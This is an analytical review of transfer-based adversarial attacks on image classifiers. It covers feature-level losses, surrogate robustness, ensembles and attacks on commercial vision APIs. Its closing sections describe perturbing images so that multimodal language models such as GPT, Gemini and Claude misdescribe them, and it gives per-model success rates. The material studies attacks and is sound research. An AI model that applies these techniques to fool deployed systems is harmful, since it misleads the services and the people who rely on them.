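When a loss has two terms, their relative sizes affect the direction of the combined gradient. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards similar features in the whole image and a random crop of it. This term helped less with the logit loss than with cross-entropy, which the paper attributes to the logit loss growing without limit while the similarity is bounded. Cross-entropy shrinks as the attack succeeds, so the similarity term has more influence.

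### Losses on the middle layers

Other attacks use the values inside the surrogate, called features, instead of its final scores. The intermediate-level attack (ILA), from Huang, Katsman and colleagues in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, starts with an image x′ that another method has already perturbed. It then looks for an image x″ that maximises

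$$\left(F_l(x'') - F_l(x)\right) \cdot \left(F_l(x') - F_l(x)\right)$$

where F_l(x) is the output of layer l. The new perturbation moves the features further in roughly the same direction as the old one. The pixel budget stays the same, but the change in the features can grow.

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of MI-FGSM with ten steps of MI-FGSM followed by ten of ILA. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, switching to ILA halfway lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy under attack from 45.1% to 37.7% and DenseNet-121's from 35.1% to 30.4%. Both attacks used 20 steps, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

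The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) weights each feature by its importance to the correct class. It hides random pixels in several copies of the image, computes the gradient of the correct logit with respect to the features of each copy, and averages the results into a set of weights Δ. The attack then minimises

$$L_{FIA} = \sum \Delta \odot F_l(x^{adv})$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This suppresses features that support the correct answer and strengthens those that count against it. Averaging over masked copies should remove some of the surrogate's quirks from the weights.

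This kind of loss can make a large difference in untargeted attacks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ILA and FIA average 34.5% and 36.2% on the 12 unseen models, only slightly above MI-FGSM's 33.1%. RPA, which computes FIA's weights from copies with masked patches, averages 57.3%. BFA, which is also designed to separate the surrogate's own features from shared ones, averages 68.9%. These averages are calculated from the individual results because several of the averages printed in the table do not match its rows. Most of the gain therefore depends on how the attack weights the features, rather than on the choice of a middle layer alone.

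Wang and colleagues say middle layers are appealing because these layers contain more information shared across designs than the final scores do. This is plausible, since the last layers turn general patterns into scores specific to one network, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation. In ResNet-18, they compared the effect of an I-FGSM perturbation with that of a perturbation made to fool many networks. The two effects became more alike in later layers, which should favour attacking late layers, but success on other models peaked when the attack targeted a middle layer. They attribute the later decline to the last layers being too close to linear, which makes the surrogate's boundary there simpler than the one most networks share. When they added three layers to the end of the network, the decline was smaller if the new layers were nonlinear.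 This supports their explanation, but the study compares perturbations inside one network and doesn't show how similar the layers of different networks are.

### Targeted results in the 2026 benchmark

Losses that damage features are of little use for targeted attacks, because destroying the evidence for one class does not create evidence for another. BFA's average success rate in the targeted tests is only 4.3%, and even against its own surrogate it succeeds on only 24.8% of images.

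Wang and colleagues also tested two feature-level methods designed for targeted attacks. Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT) adjusts an existing perturbation to strengthen the target class's features at a middle layer and suppress those of the original class. Clean feature mixup (CFM) randomly mixes the perturbed image's features with those of other, clean images inside the surrogate. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) notes that CFM needs these additional images. CFM changes what the surrogate computes more than what the attack maximises, so it has as much in common with image transformations as with new losses.

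These are the benchmark's results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Average, all 13 models | Average, 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré and triplet (Po+Trip) | 100.0% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 97.3% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| Logit margin (Weng and colleagues) | 56.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 37.7% | 32.4% |
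| *Everywhere Attack* | 99.8% | 41.3% | 36.4% |
| Learned transformations (L2T) | 100.0% | 56.6% | 53.0% |

Wang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that attacks on intermediate features "consistently" outperform attacks on the output logits. They count Po+Trip, FFT and CFM as intermediate-level attacks, but Po+Trip and FFT score below the two logit losses, and the gap is wider on unseen models. Po+Trip should also be counted as a logit attack, since it is computed from the output logits. Only CFM supports the claim, and its advantage may come from its random mixing rather than the choice of layer.

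The logit attacks may be stronger than the table suggests. Oddly, with 300 steps and full access to ResNet-50, they fooled it on only 57% of images, while Po+Trip fooled it on 100%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the logit loss transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 on 62.7% of images, compared with 22.8% in the benchmark. Those tests added input diversity and blurring, while the benchmark's default for new losses is momentum alone, so the results are not directly comparable. The lack of input diversity could explain the weaker transfer, but not the failures on ResNet-50 itself.

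Zhao and colleagues had already found that input diversity on its own greatly improved targeted transfer, while momentum or blurring on its own did little. The attacks at the top of the table fit this finding. *Everywhere Attack* splits the image into many small regions and feeds them to the surrogate together, so that the perturbation covers more of the image. L2T varies the image at every step. Although it was not designed for targeted attacks, it beats *Everywhere Attack* on all seven unseen ordinary classifiers. Part of its lead may come from computing several gradients per step.

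Newer work changes the loss and the source of variation together, so their separate effects are harder to judge. In *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) again push the image away from classes other than the target. They report gains of 16.1% on convolutional networks and 21.4% on transformers over earlier "competition-based" attacks, but their method also adds a new form of competition during the attack. Light adversarial training of the surrogate can also make targeted perturbations transfer much better.

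Targeted attacks still fail almost completely against most defences. L2T succeeds on 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained model, 0.0% against randomised smoothing, 2.7% against NRP and 2.9% against DiffPure. The exception is the denoiser HGD, where L2T succeeds on 86.8%, about as often as on ordinary classifiers. OPS is reported to succeed on 36% to 70% of images against the five defences, but on only 13% to 34% against the unseen ordinary classifiers. It would be surprising if an attack worked better against every defence than against any undefended model, so an error in the table or a different way of counting seems more likely.

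Li, Deng and colleagues had more success against adversarially trained networks. With cross-entropy and input diversity alone, the success rate was only 0.5% to 1.1% on three such networks. Blurring the gradient raised this to between 6.1% and 13.7%, and adding the Poincaré and triplet losses raised it to between 8.4% and 18.1%. But their surrogates included other adversarially trained networks, so the attack was optimised on models much like its targets.

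## How much depends on the surrogate model?

Maho and colleagues found in tests that the choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of attack. A real attacker can't try every surrogate on the target, so it is useful to know which properties make a model a good surrogate.

### Design, size and accuracy

In the 2018 paper that introduced their variance-reduced attack, Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that perturbations transfer better between models with similar designs, and that the best surrogates had few parameters and a low test error. The result on size agrees with what Demontis and colleagues found for low-complexity models.

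A surrogate's accuracy is a poor predictor of transfer success among models that are already accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained many versions of a ResNet, nearly all with over 90% accuracy, and found a correlation between accuracy and transfer success of between −0.26 and 0.29, depending on the target and the budget. Such a narrow range of accuracies makes a correlation hard to detect, so a very inaccurate classifier may still be a bad surrogate.

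Perturbations transfer better when the surrogate and target have similar designs. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found unusually strong transfer from DenseNet-121 to the larger DenseNet-201, and from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7. But transfer can still be weak within a family. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran targeted attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50. The attacks succeeded 77.9% of the time on DenseNet-121 but only 15.3% of the time on ResNet-50 v2, a revised version of the surrogate's design. Differences in how the two targets were trained may explain this.

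The gap between convolutional networks and vision transformers is larger, but it may mainly affect perturbations made on convolutional networks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM perturbations from ResNet-50 fooled the three unseen convolutional networks 49.6% of the time on average and the four transformers 22.8% of the time. One of the benchmark's attacks that use the transformer ViT as the surrogate, TGR, scales down the gradients inside ViT and masks the most extreme ones. Its perturbations fooled four convolutional networks 68.9% of the time on average and the three other transformers 68.5% of the time. The table has no plain MI-FGSM attack from ViT, so the ResNet-50 and ViT results are not strictly comparable.

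Zhang and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training transformers, rather than their design, limits their value as surrogates.

### Does similarity of representation predict transfer?

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether networks that represent images in similar ways are also easier to attack through one another. They compared 20 convolutional networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores two layers by their activations on the same images. In its linear form,

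$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Each row of X and Y holds one image's activations, with each column's mean subtracted. ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the two layers represent the images identically, apart from rotation and scale. The similarity of two networks, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.32 to 0.57.

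Klause and Bunzel then ran 14 attacks on each network and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the others. Using ordinary correlation coefficients, they found no consistent relationship between similarity and transfer. They also trained a decision tree on 80% of the data to predict the success rate for each pair from its similarity score and the number of layers in each network, and tested it on the rest.

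| Attacks | Predictions within 1 point | Error compared with always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, using only the surrogate's outputs | 96% | 99% lower |
| Targeted Carlini–Wagner | 91% | 98% lower |
| PGD and FGSM | 1% to 4% | 6% to 19% higher |
| All attacks together | 4% to 8% | 2% to 25% higher |

The tree did well only on attacks whose success hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Even there, it could have learned which targets are easy to fool instead of relying on similarity, because the number of layers nearly identifies a network and the same networks appeared in the training and test data. Predicting from the layer counts alone would show how much similarity adds, and testing on networks left out of training would show whether the result generalises.

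The success rates are also strange. The minimum-distance attacks Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool succeeded over 90% of the time after transfer, while direct attacks averaged 87%. Untargeted PGD succeeded less often (46%) than targeted PGD (75%). The transfer figures would make more sense as the share of images the target still classified correctly, although that would not explain the figure for direct attacks. The study therefore gives little reason to think CKA predicts transfer.

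### Slightly robust surrogates

How a surrogate was trained seems to matter more than its design. Springer and colleagues used ResNet-50 surrogates adversarially trained against perturbations of different L2 sizes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The smallest, 0.1, would change each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level if spread evenly over an image. The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps at 16/255, with momentum, input diversity and a blurred gradient.

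| L2 size in training | Loss | Average of eight convolutional networks | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | Cross-entropy | 12.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0 (ordinary) | Logit | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 53.5% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | Logit | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 61.2% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| 1 | Logit | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions, so it differs from the surrogates in design and training task. Attacks from the ordinary surrogate almost never worked on CLIP, but more than a quarter of those from the most robust surrogate in the table did.

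Changing the surrogate also had a larger effect than changing the loss. Cross-entropy on a slightly robust surrogate beat the logit loss on an ordinary one. The advantage of the logit loss depends on the surrogate, since it disappeared on convolutional networks at a training size of 1.

Success on convolutional networks peaked when the surrogate was trained on perturbations of size 0.1, then fell as the surrogate became more robust. Springer and colleagues suggest that a more robust surrogate ignores some of the fragile patterns that ordinary networks use. But against adversarially trained targets, success kept rising with the surrogate's robustness.

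### Smoothness against alignment

Zhang and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off between gradient alignment and the smoothness of the surrogate's loss. They measure smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss in any direction around a clean image, averaged over images:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2\, \ell(x,y)\right)\right]$$

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. A lower σ means a smoother loss, so the surrogate's gradient changes less as the attack moves away from the original image.

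σ fell steeply at first and then levelled off as the perturbations used in adversarial training grew. A little robustness therefore brings most of the smoothness and reduces alignment only slightly, while training with larger perturbations mainly reduces alignment further.

To test the idea more widely, they trained surrogates in several other ways. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Label smoothing moves some of the probability from the correct class to the others. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change a little. The gradient penalty discourages steep changes in the loss as the input changes, and the Jacobian penalty does the same for the logits. These are the success rates of untargeted PGD on VGG-16 at 8/255, from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNette:

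| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Strong CutMix | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Strong mixup | 27.6% | 11.5% |
| Strong label smoothing | 46.8% | 9.1% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 52.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| Jacobian penalty | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| SAM | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 96.6% | 76.6% |

Mixup and CutMix help a network classify new images, but they made it a much worse surrogate. Label smoothing made the loss smoother but reduced alignment so much that transfer fell. SAM smoothed the loss less than the two penalties did, but it improved alignment, which may explain why it matched them on CIFAR-10.

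Across all these surrogates, transfer success correlated with alignment at 0.59 to 0.92 and with smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77. Together, the two explained 69% to 92% of the variation in success, depending on the target and the budget. On CIFAR-10, smoothness mattered more and alignment less at larger budgets, as one would expect if the gradient at the clean image becomes less informative further from that image.

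Closer gradient alignment with the target doesn't guarantee better transfer. When the target was a VGG-16 trained with mixup, a surrogate also trained with mixup had gradients closer to the target's than an ordinary surrogate did (a cosine of 0.16, compared with 0.04). But the ordinary surrogate's perturbations succeeded more often, 69% of the time compared with 54%.

### Do robust models share a weakness?

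Awad and colleagues compared four small surrogates, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, on eight larger designs that also came in both versions. They trained the robust models against perturbations of 2/255 and attacked at 16/255. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over copies of the image at different brightness levels. These are the targets' average accuracies on 2,000 perturbed images, so lower numbers mean better transfer:

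| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

These accuracies also need correcting for the mistakes models make on clean images. The larger robust models in the study classified about 65% of clean images correctly. From that baseline, attacks from robust surrogates eliminated about 80% of the robust targets' correct answers, and attacks from ordinary surrogates eliminated about 26%. The paper gives no clean accuracy for the ordinary targets. If it was around 80%, robust surrogates eliminated about two thirds of their correct answers and ordinary surrogates just under 60%. Attacks from robust surrogates therefore still transfer better, and their advantage is much larger on robust targets.

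Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Untargeted attacks on their more robust VGG-16 target succeeded 22.5% of the time when crafted on an ordinary surrogate and 69.6% of the time when crafted on one trained the same way as the target.

An earlier result in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) agrees with Awad and colleagues. When Madry and colleagues attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network, perturbations from a separately trained robust copy did more damage than perturbations from an ordinary copy. They also reported that transferred attacks became less effective as they increased the networks' capacity and trained them against stronger attacks. This seems to contradict the findings above, but they were making both models in a pair more robust, and a more robust target is harder to fool even if the surrogate has also improved.

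The perturbation budgets differ too. Madry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of the size the networks had been trained to resist. Awad and colleagues used perturbations eight times that size, though their robust models had lost most of their accuracy to direct attacks at 5/255. The models resist such large perturbations so little that the similarity between their gradients probably matters more than their robustness. Repeating the robust-to-robust tests at every budget from 2/255 to 16/255 would show where the pattern changes.

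Awad and colleagues warn that widespread adversarial training could give attackers better surrogates, but their evidence is for light training, and making a surrogate more robust doesn't always improve transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to direct attacks and found no consistent link between a surrogate's resistance and how well its perturbations transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across the attacks. All of these models were already defended, so the result doesn't contradict the benefit of slight robustness.

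*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also points out that a high success rate on ordinary targets may come from the choice of surrogate rather than a better attack. It argues that a good surrogate has a small set of sensitive pixels, which other systems with the same kind of robustness are likely to share.

### Changing how gradients flow

An attacker can also alter the surrogate's gradients without retraining it. A ResNet consists of blocks that add a correction to their input, z_{i+1} = z_i + f_i(z_i). The part that passes z_i along unchanged is called a skip connection. The skip gradient method (SGM) leaves the predictions alone but shrinks the gradient through each correction by a factor γ below 1:

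$$\frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} = 1 + \gamma\, \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i}$$

A gradient path through three corrections then has a weight of γ³, or one eighth if γ is 0.5, while a path that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight. The attack therefore relies less on long chains of learned layers, which may be more specific to the surrogate.

Other methods change the activation function. Most convolutional networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so blocks their gradient. LinBP computes gradients as if some of the ReLUs weren't there. Intrinsic adversarial attack (IAA) replaces ReLU with a smooth curve and also scales the corrections. Backward propagation attack (BPA) keeps ReLU for the predictions but computes the gradient with the slope of the smooth function SiLU, which is 0.45 at an input of −0.1, where ReLU's slope is 0. BPA also smooths max-pooling,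 which normally passes the gradient only to the largest value in each group.

Distribution-relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate's weights instead. Besides the usual classification loss, it penalises the distance between two gradients:

$$\left\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y\mid x) - \nabla_x \log p_D(x\mid y)\right\rVert^2$$

Moving the image along the first gradient makes the surrogate more confident in class y. Moving it along the second makes the image more typical of class y in the real data distribution, which training has to estimate. If the two gradients match, an attack that lowers the surrogate's confidence also makes the image less typical of its class. Other models trained on similar images should then be less confident in class y too.

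These are the benchmark results, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Method | What it changes | Average, all 13 models | Average, 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| SGM | Weight of skip connections | 46.5% | 42.1% |
| LinBP | Gradient through ReLU | 46.6% | 42.1% |
| IAA | Activation and corrections | 48.1% | 43.7% |
| BPA | Gradient through ReLU and max-pooling | 66.5% | 64.0% |
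| DRA | Weights, by fine-tuning | 86.4% | 85.8% |

DRA comes close to the 90.4% scored by OPS, the best image-transformation attack. Most of DRA's extra computation happens before the attack, while OPS needs many extra gradients for every image. DRA also works unusually well on defences, scoring 70.8% on the adversarially trained model. If that model's clean error is 39.1%, DRA flips about half of its correct answers, while MI-FGSM flips about 2%.

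It is less clear that matching the data distribution causes the gain. DRA's penalty also discourages large, irregular gradients, much like the gradient penalty that Zhang and colleagues tested, so the gain may come from a smoother surrogate. Fine-tuning the same ResNet-50 with a plain gradient penalty or light adversarial training would control for this, but the benchmark includes neither.

### Using several surrogates

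Attacking several models at once helps because their gradients partly agree. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a component that all models share and a component of its own, with the individual components equally long and perpendicular to one another. If any two models' gradients have a cosine of c, the average over K surrogates has this cosine with the gradient of an unseen target:

$$\cos\theta_K = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)/K}}$$

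For c = 0.02, which is within the range Yanpei Liu and colleagues measured on ImageNet, the cosine is 0.02 with one surrogate, 0.04 with four and 0.11 with 64. It cannot exceed √c, or 0.14, because the target also has a component of its own. Surrogates with similar designs or training share some of their quirks, so adding more of them should help less.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested ensembles of up to 64 ImageNet models on seven other classifiers. They ran targeted attacks at 8/255 on 100 images, using a method that combines altered image frequencies with CWA, an ensemble attack that favours agreement between surrogates. The success rate roughly followed

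$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where T is the number of surrogates, so each doubling added about the same number of points. The pattern also held for defended targets, and success on the image-cleaning defence HGD rose by more than 70%. It can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate stops at 100%. Untargeted attacks reached that limit so quickly that the researchers had to lower the budget to 2/255 to see a trend.

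Averaging may not account for the whole increase, because a larger random selection is also more likely to include one model whose perturbations transfer well to the target. Comparing each ensemble with its best single member would separate the two effects.

Liu and colleagues also found that MI-FGSM improved less as they added models. The combined gradient shrank towards zero, which they attribute to conflict between the surrogates. But the size of the gradient doesn't affect MI-FGSM's steps, so noise in the gradient's direction is a more likely cause of the smaller improvement.

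Theory gives only loose support for the scaling law. Liu and colleagues prove that if the surrogates are independent draws from one distribution of models, the attack's loss approaches the best achievable loss at a rate of about D/(2T), where D is the number of input values and T is the number of surrogates. For an ImageNet image and 64 surrogates, D/(2T) is about 1,176, while a model that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy loss of only 6.9. The formula describes very large ensembles and can't predict the result for 64 models. Liu and colleagues also note that their public ImageNet models aren't independent draws, and they treat the theorem only as a sign of convergence.

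*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) frames the problem similarly. An attacker wants a high average loss over all models but can maximise it only over the available surrogates. The paper analyses the gap between these two averages in terms of the ensemble's diversity and complexity.

An attack can save computation by using fewer surrogates at each step, and varying them between steps can make up for much of the lost variety. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) compared an attack that used all four surrogates at every step with one that selected two of the four each time. Selecting two reduced the average success rate from 45.2% to 44.4% and the time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes.

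### Is plain averaging good enough?

Wang and colleagues' benchmark results hardly support their conclusion that methods which adjust the weights or regularise the gradients beat equal weighting. The first five attacks below use ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates, so the last column leaves out all four.

| Attack | How it combines models | Average, all 13 models | Average, other nine models |
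|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Equal weights | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| AdaEA | Adapts the weights | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| SVRE | Corrects for differences between gradients | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | Learns the weights during the attack | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| CWA | Favours flat regions and agreeing gradients | 59.7% | 43.2% |
| MBA | Samples many versions of a fine-tuned surrogate | 74.1% | 63.0% |

Of the four methods that Wang and colleagues cite for this claim, only AdaEA beats the plain ensemble, and by less than half a point. CWA's low score is surprising, since Liu and colleagues relied on it for their scaling results. They ran their attack for 40 steps instead of ten and used far more surrogates, so CWA may need longer attacks or larger ensembles.

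MBA does clearly better than equal weighting. It fine-tunes a surrogate to estimate a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that are plausible given the training data, then attacks several models sampled from it. LGV, which collects copies of the surrogate during further training, averages only 44.4% on the same nine models, so sampling nearby models is not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that LGV's extra training can harm a good surrogate. When they applied it to a CIFAR-10 network trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty, success on VGG-16 at 4/255 fell from 70.2% to 61.1%.

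A single modified surrogate can also outperform an ensemble of ordinary ones. On those nine models, BPA averages 54.6% and DRA 82.2% with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

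## Do the same factors hold for deployed systems and other kinds of model?

In most laboratory tests, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same data and the same classes. By contrast, a commercial image service's design and training data are secret, and it returns several labels from a very long list, with confidence scores.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested whether laboratory findings hold for four such services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. For each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces by gender, they combined 20 surrogates with nine attacks and used each of the 180 resulting settings to perturb 200 images, for a total of 36,000 perturbed images per task. The L∞ budget was 25.5/255, well above the usual 16/255, and they concede that it left some visible noise.

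Scoring was awkward because a service may reasonably label a baseball "sport". Mao and colleagues therefore listed acceptable labels by hand for each of ten object classes and ignored labels with low confidence. An attack succeeded if no acceptable label remained. They also counted how often the service returned the same wrong class as the surrogate. These are the averages for objects, with ResNet surrogates:

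| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong class returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

On faces, the rates were between 2.8% and 11.7% on the three services that offer gender classification.

The first column includes mistakes the services would have made anyway. There can't be many of these on AWS and Aliyun, where the totals are so low, and Mao and colleagues report that all four services had similar accuracy on clean images. The second column is harder to interpret. A service can return both the right class and the wrong one, so Aliyun's second figure can exceed its first. Mao and colleagues take this column as evidence that targeted attacks do work on real services, but the "target" was often whichever wrong class the surrogate assigned.

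The choice of service explained about 65% of the variation in the first score, and the choice of attack another 24%. Pretraining the surrogate and changing its training data together explained about 1%.

These rates are for the services as they were in 2022 or earlier. Providers can replace their models at any time, so the rates are weak evidence of how vulnerable the services are now. The comparisons among attacks and among surrogates are more likely to still hold.

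### Which laboratory findings held?

Single-step attacks still beat iterative ones. Averaged over the services, FGSM caused errors on 7 percentage points more images than PGD with a ResNet surrogate, and 15 points more with a VGG surrogate. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between FGSM and I-FGSM in the laboratory. But none of the nine attacks used momentum or random transformations, so FGSM was compared only with weak iterative attacks. Zhao and colleagues used both in their attack on Google's service, which succeeded about half the time with a smaller budget.

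The perturbation's L2 norm also mattered, as it had in laboratory studies. Its correlation with the error rate was above 0.8, while the L∞ norm's was at most 0.41. The L∞ correlation may be low partly because most of the attacks used the full L∞ budget, so their L∞ norms hardly varied.

Mao and colleagues therefore tried making perturbations as large as possible in L2 without using gradients. They randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full budget, and drew new noise until the surrogate made a mistake or they had tried 1,000 times. These images caused errors 39.1% of the time on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on AWS. The average is 29%, compared with about 21% for FGSM from ResNet surrogates.

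This does support the importance of L2 size, as they argue, but it also raises a doubt about the whole study. Random noise doesn't exploit a weakness that two models share in the way a gradient attack does, so at this budget some of what counts as transfer may just be the services' difficulty with noisy pictures. Testing noise of the same size without first selecting it on a surrogate would have been a useful control.

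The results for surrogate depth are less convincing. Demontis and colleagues had found that perturbations made on simpler surrogates transfer better. On the services, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on objects, although the deepest did about 2 points worse on faces. Among VGG networks, VGG-16 beat VGG-11 by 7.8 points, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11. Mao and colleagues conclude that a medium depth is best. But the VGG result depends on VGG-16 alone, and its advantage could easily be a peculiarity of its weights. Training several networks at each depth would help to test this.

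They also found that no architecture family was best under every attack, whereas an earlier laboratory study had found that only VGG perturbations transferred well outside their own family. The newer paper's regressions still imply a higher average error rate for VGG-16 (about 22%) than for the ResNets (14%).

Adversarial training of the surrogate made little difference in Mao and colleagues' study. It added about 1 point on objects and subtracted about 2 on faces, whereas Springer and colleagues measured large gains with slightly robust surrogates. This is weak evidence against Springer and colleagues' laboratory result, because the two studies used different training methods and Mao and colleagues trained on only about 5,000 object images.

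Finally, Mao and colleagues examined the surrogate's confidence in its wrong answer. The Carlini–Wagner attack sets this with κ, the required gap between the top two logits. Scaling up all the logits enlarges this gap without changing any prediction, so they also measured the gap between the top two probabilities. The chance of success rose almost in proportion to the probability gap on all four services, but had no clear relation to the logit gap on most of them. When they raised κ from 60 to 200, about a quarter of the attacks no longer found a perturbation, and transfer to AWS didn't improve.

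The probability gap depends on scale too. With two classes, doubling a logit gap of 2 raises the probability gap from 0.76 to 0.96. The probability gap is also almost the same for all perturbations once the surrogate is nearly certain, which is where the logit loss gained its advantage in long targeted attacks. The finding probably means that images that barely fool the surrogate transfer badly, not that an attack should stop once the probability is high.

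### Models that take both images and text

Multimodal language models take images and text as input and answer in words. They have no fixed list of classes, so a targeted attack needs another kind of goal. In recent attacks, the attacker perturbs one picture until a surrogate's image encoder gives it an internal representation similar to that of a second picture, say of boats in a marina. The attack succeeds if the target model then describes the first picture as if it were the second.

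The surrogates are usually public CLIP encoders. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes M-Attack, which used three of them and a perturbation budget of 16/255. On 100 images, it succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These rates depend heavily on the definition of success. The target model describes both pictures, and a language model rates the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success, although their scale defines 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". In a larger test on 1,000 images, the success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at that threshold, 61.4% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 0.8.

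They also labelled the pictures with keywords by hand. On GPT-4o, 82% of descriptions matched at least a quarter of the second picture's keywords, but only 13% matched all of them. An older attack scored at most 2% under the same rules, so chance doesn't explain the matches, and most of the successes are real but partial.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example of a partial success in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. They perturbed a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top.

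Nie and colleagues tested M-Attack and a new method, O-Attack, on 24 models, with a stricter threshold of 0.5. The scoring instructions, the budget and the three surrogates were the same as in Li and colleagues' study, which allows a rough comparison between generations of models:

| Model family | M-Attack, older version | M-Attack, newer version | O-Attack, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 61.4% (GPT-4o) | 29.1% (GPT-5.4) | 77.2% |
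| Gemini | 44.4% (2.0 Flash) | 38.2% (3.1 Flash-Lite) | 80.9% |
| Claude | 5.5% (3.5 Sonnet) | 42.8% (Sonnet 4.6) | 81.6% |

GPT became harder to fool with the old attack, while Claude became much easier to fool. The two studies may have used different picture pairs, but that could hardly explain Claude's rise from 5.5% to 42.8%. So a newer model isn't necessarily safer, and a model that one attack rarely fools can be fooled more often by a better attack.

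The test used one of Google's smaller Gemini models. The paper calls one target Grok 4.3 in its results but Grok 4.1 Fast in its list of model identifiers, so it is unclear which version the score is for.

### What moved success on multimodal models?

Larger perturbation budgets greatly increased success. Raising M-Attack's budget from 4/255 to 8/255 and then 16/255 increased its success rate on GPT-4o from 26% to 82% and then 95%, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 1% to 5% and then 29%. Nie and colleagues found the same trend on six newer models, where O-Attack's average success rate rose from 47.7% at 8/255 to 81.4% at 16/255.

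L2 size didn't predict which attack was best. At the same L∞ budget, M-Attack's perturbations had a smaller L2 norm than those of two earlier attacks, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, but they succeeded on GPT-4o 95% of the time, compared with 42% for AnyAttack and 9% for SSA-CWA. Among the weak attacks on the image services, size seemed to matter most, but here M-Attack's better direction clearly mattered more.

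Random cropping accounted for much of that better direction. At each step, M-Attack computes the gradient on a different crop of the picture. Without the crops, the attack again overfitted to the surrogates. The perturbed picture came closer to the second one in their representations, but most attacks on the commercial models failed. Shifts and rotations also worked reasonably well, but changes of colour did not. Cropping the second picture, the one the attack imitates, made little difference.

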